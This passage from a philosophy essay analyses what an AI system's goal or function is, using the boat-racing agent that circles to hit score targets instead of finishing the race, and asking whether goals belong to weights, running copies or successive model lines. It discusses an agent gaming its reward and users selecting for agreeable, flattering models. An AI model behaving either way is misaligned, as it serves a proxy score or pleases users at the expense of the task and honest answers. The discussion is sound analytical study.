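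Longy's theory makes it less clear whether the steering has the function of finishing, because the answer depends on which kind the agent belongs to. If the kind is reinforcement learners in racing games, many members may be able to finish, but if it is only agents trained on this particular score, perhaps almost none can. Her condition requires only that the probability of finishing be above zero, but that probability must also help explain why the agent exists, which is hard to believe if it is tiny.

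Even if finishing is a derived function of the steering, it isn't a good candidate for the agent's goal, because the agent never adjusted its behaviour to get closer to the finish. It did time its turns to meet the targets, and it kept circling despite fires and crashes. Training had strengthened this steering because it hit targets, so hitting targets is a plausible goal by the standard drawn from the plankton. The agent's own training is a better guide to its goal than the designers' history, which explains what people had hoped it would do.

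More than two histories could be considered. The game's makers had purposes, evolution shaped the makers' minds, and a company may later use a trained model for something else entirely. The choice of history still isn't arbitrary, because it depends on the question. The targets help explain why the boat turns left at a certain moment, but to understand why OpenAI was disappointed, one needs to know about the race.

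### Weights, copies and successive models

If a history belongs to the model, we still need to know whether the model is the weights, a running copy, or a line of successive models.

Strictly speaking, a set of weights can't have learned anything. When the two-action learner's weight rose from 0 to 0.5, training replaced one number with another. The boat agent's final weights didn't exist until its last training step, so that exact set of numbers had no earlier successes. Training changed the network, which held one set of weights after another, much as learning changes a dog. A stored file of weights might have functions, as an animal's genes do, but it can't have a goal, because it does nothing by itself.

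A running copy of a language model behaves, but it may not have been trained itself, because a company can start thousands of copies after training has finished. The copies can still have a selection history, just as a sheepdog has one even though breeders chose its distant ancestors before it was born. Like the vehicle with copied weights, the running copies can inherit the functions that training gave the original network.

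Copies can then differ in what they are for. Dennett says that the coin device gets a new function in Panama if someone there selects it for detecting quarter-balboas, but not if it arrives by mistake. Similarly, a company that chooses a language model to sort invoices might give its copies that function without changing their weights. Heylighen points out that the record of a conversation also affects a model's later answers. Two copies with the same trained dispositions can therefore work towards different things. Fourie distinguishes the trained model from the service that a company builds around it, and allows each to have its own imposed ends.

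Some selection histories span several models. Heylighen thinks users' demands act on technologies as a kind of selection. Suppose users prefer models that agree with them, and a company makes each new model a little more agreeable because the last one was popular. The fifth model is agreeable partly because the fourth was popular. As with a breed of dog, this history covers several generations, so no single model's training contains all of it.

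A puppy inherits its parents' genes, but it is less clear what one model passes on to the next. Developers can start a new model from the old weights or train one from scratch with similar code and data. Longy observes that the boundaries between types of artefact are vaguer than those between types of organism. A spacecraft for Mars could be a modified version of one built for the Moon or the first of a new type, and nothing determines which. Similarly, a model trained from scratch could be the next in an existing line or the start of a new one.

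Which history we use affects what counts as a failure. Suppose developers train the sixth model in the line from scratch, rewarding only accurate answers, and it often tells users that they are wrong. If the history of the whole line counts, the model may be failing to do something that made its predecessors successful, but if only the training of its own network counts, it is doing what it was selected for.
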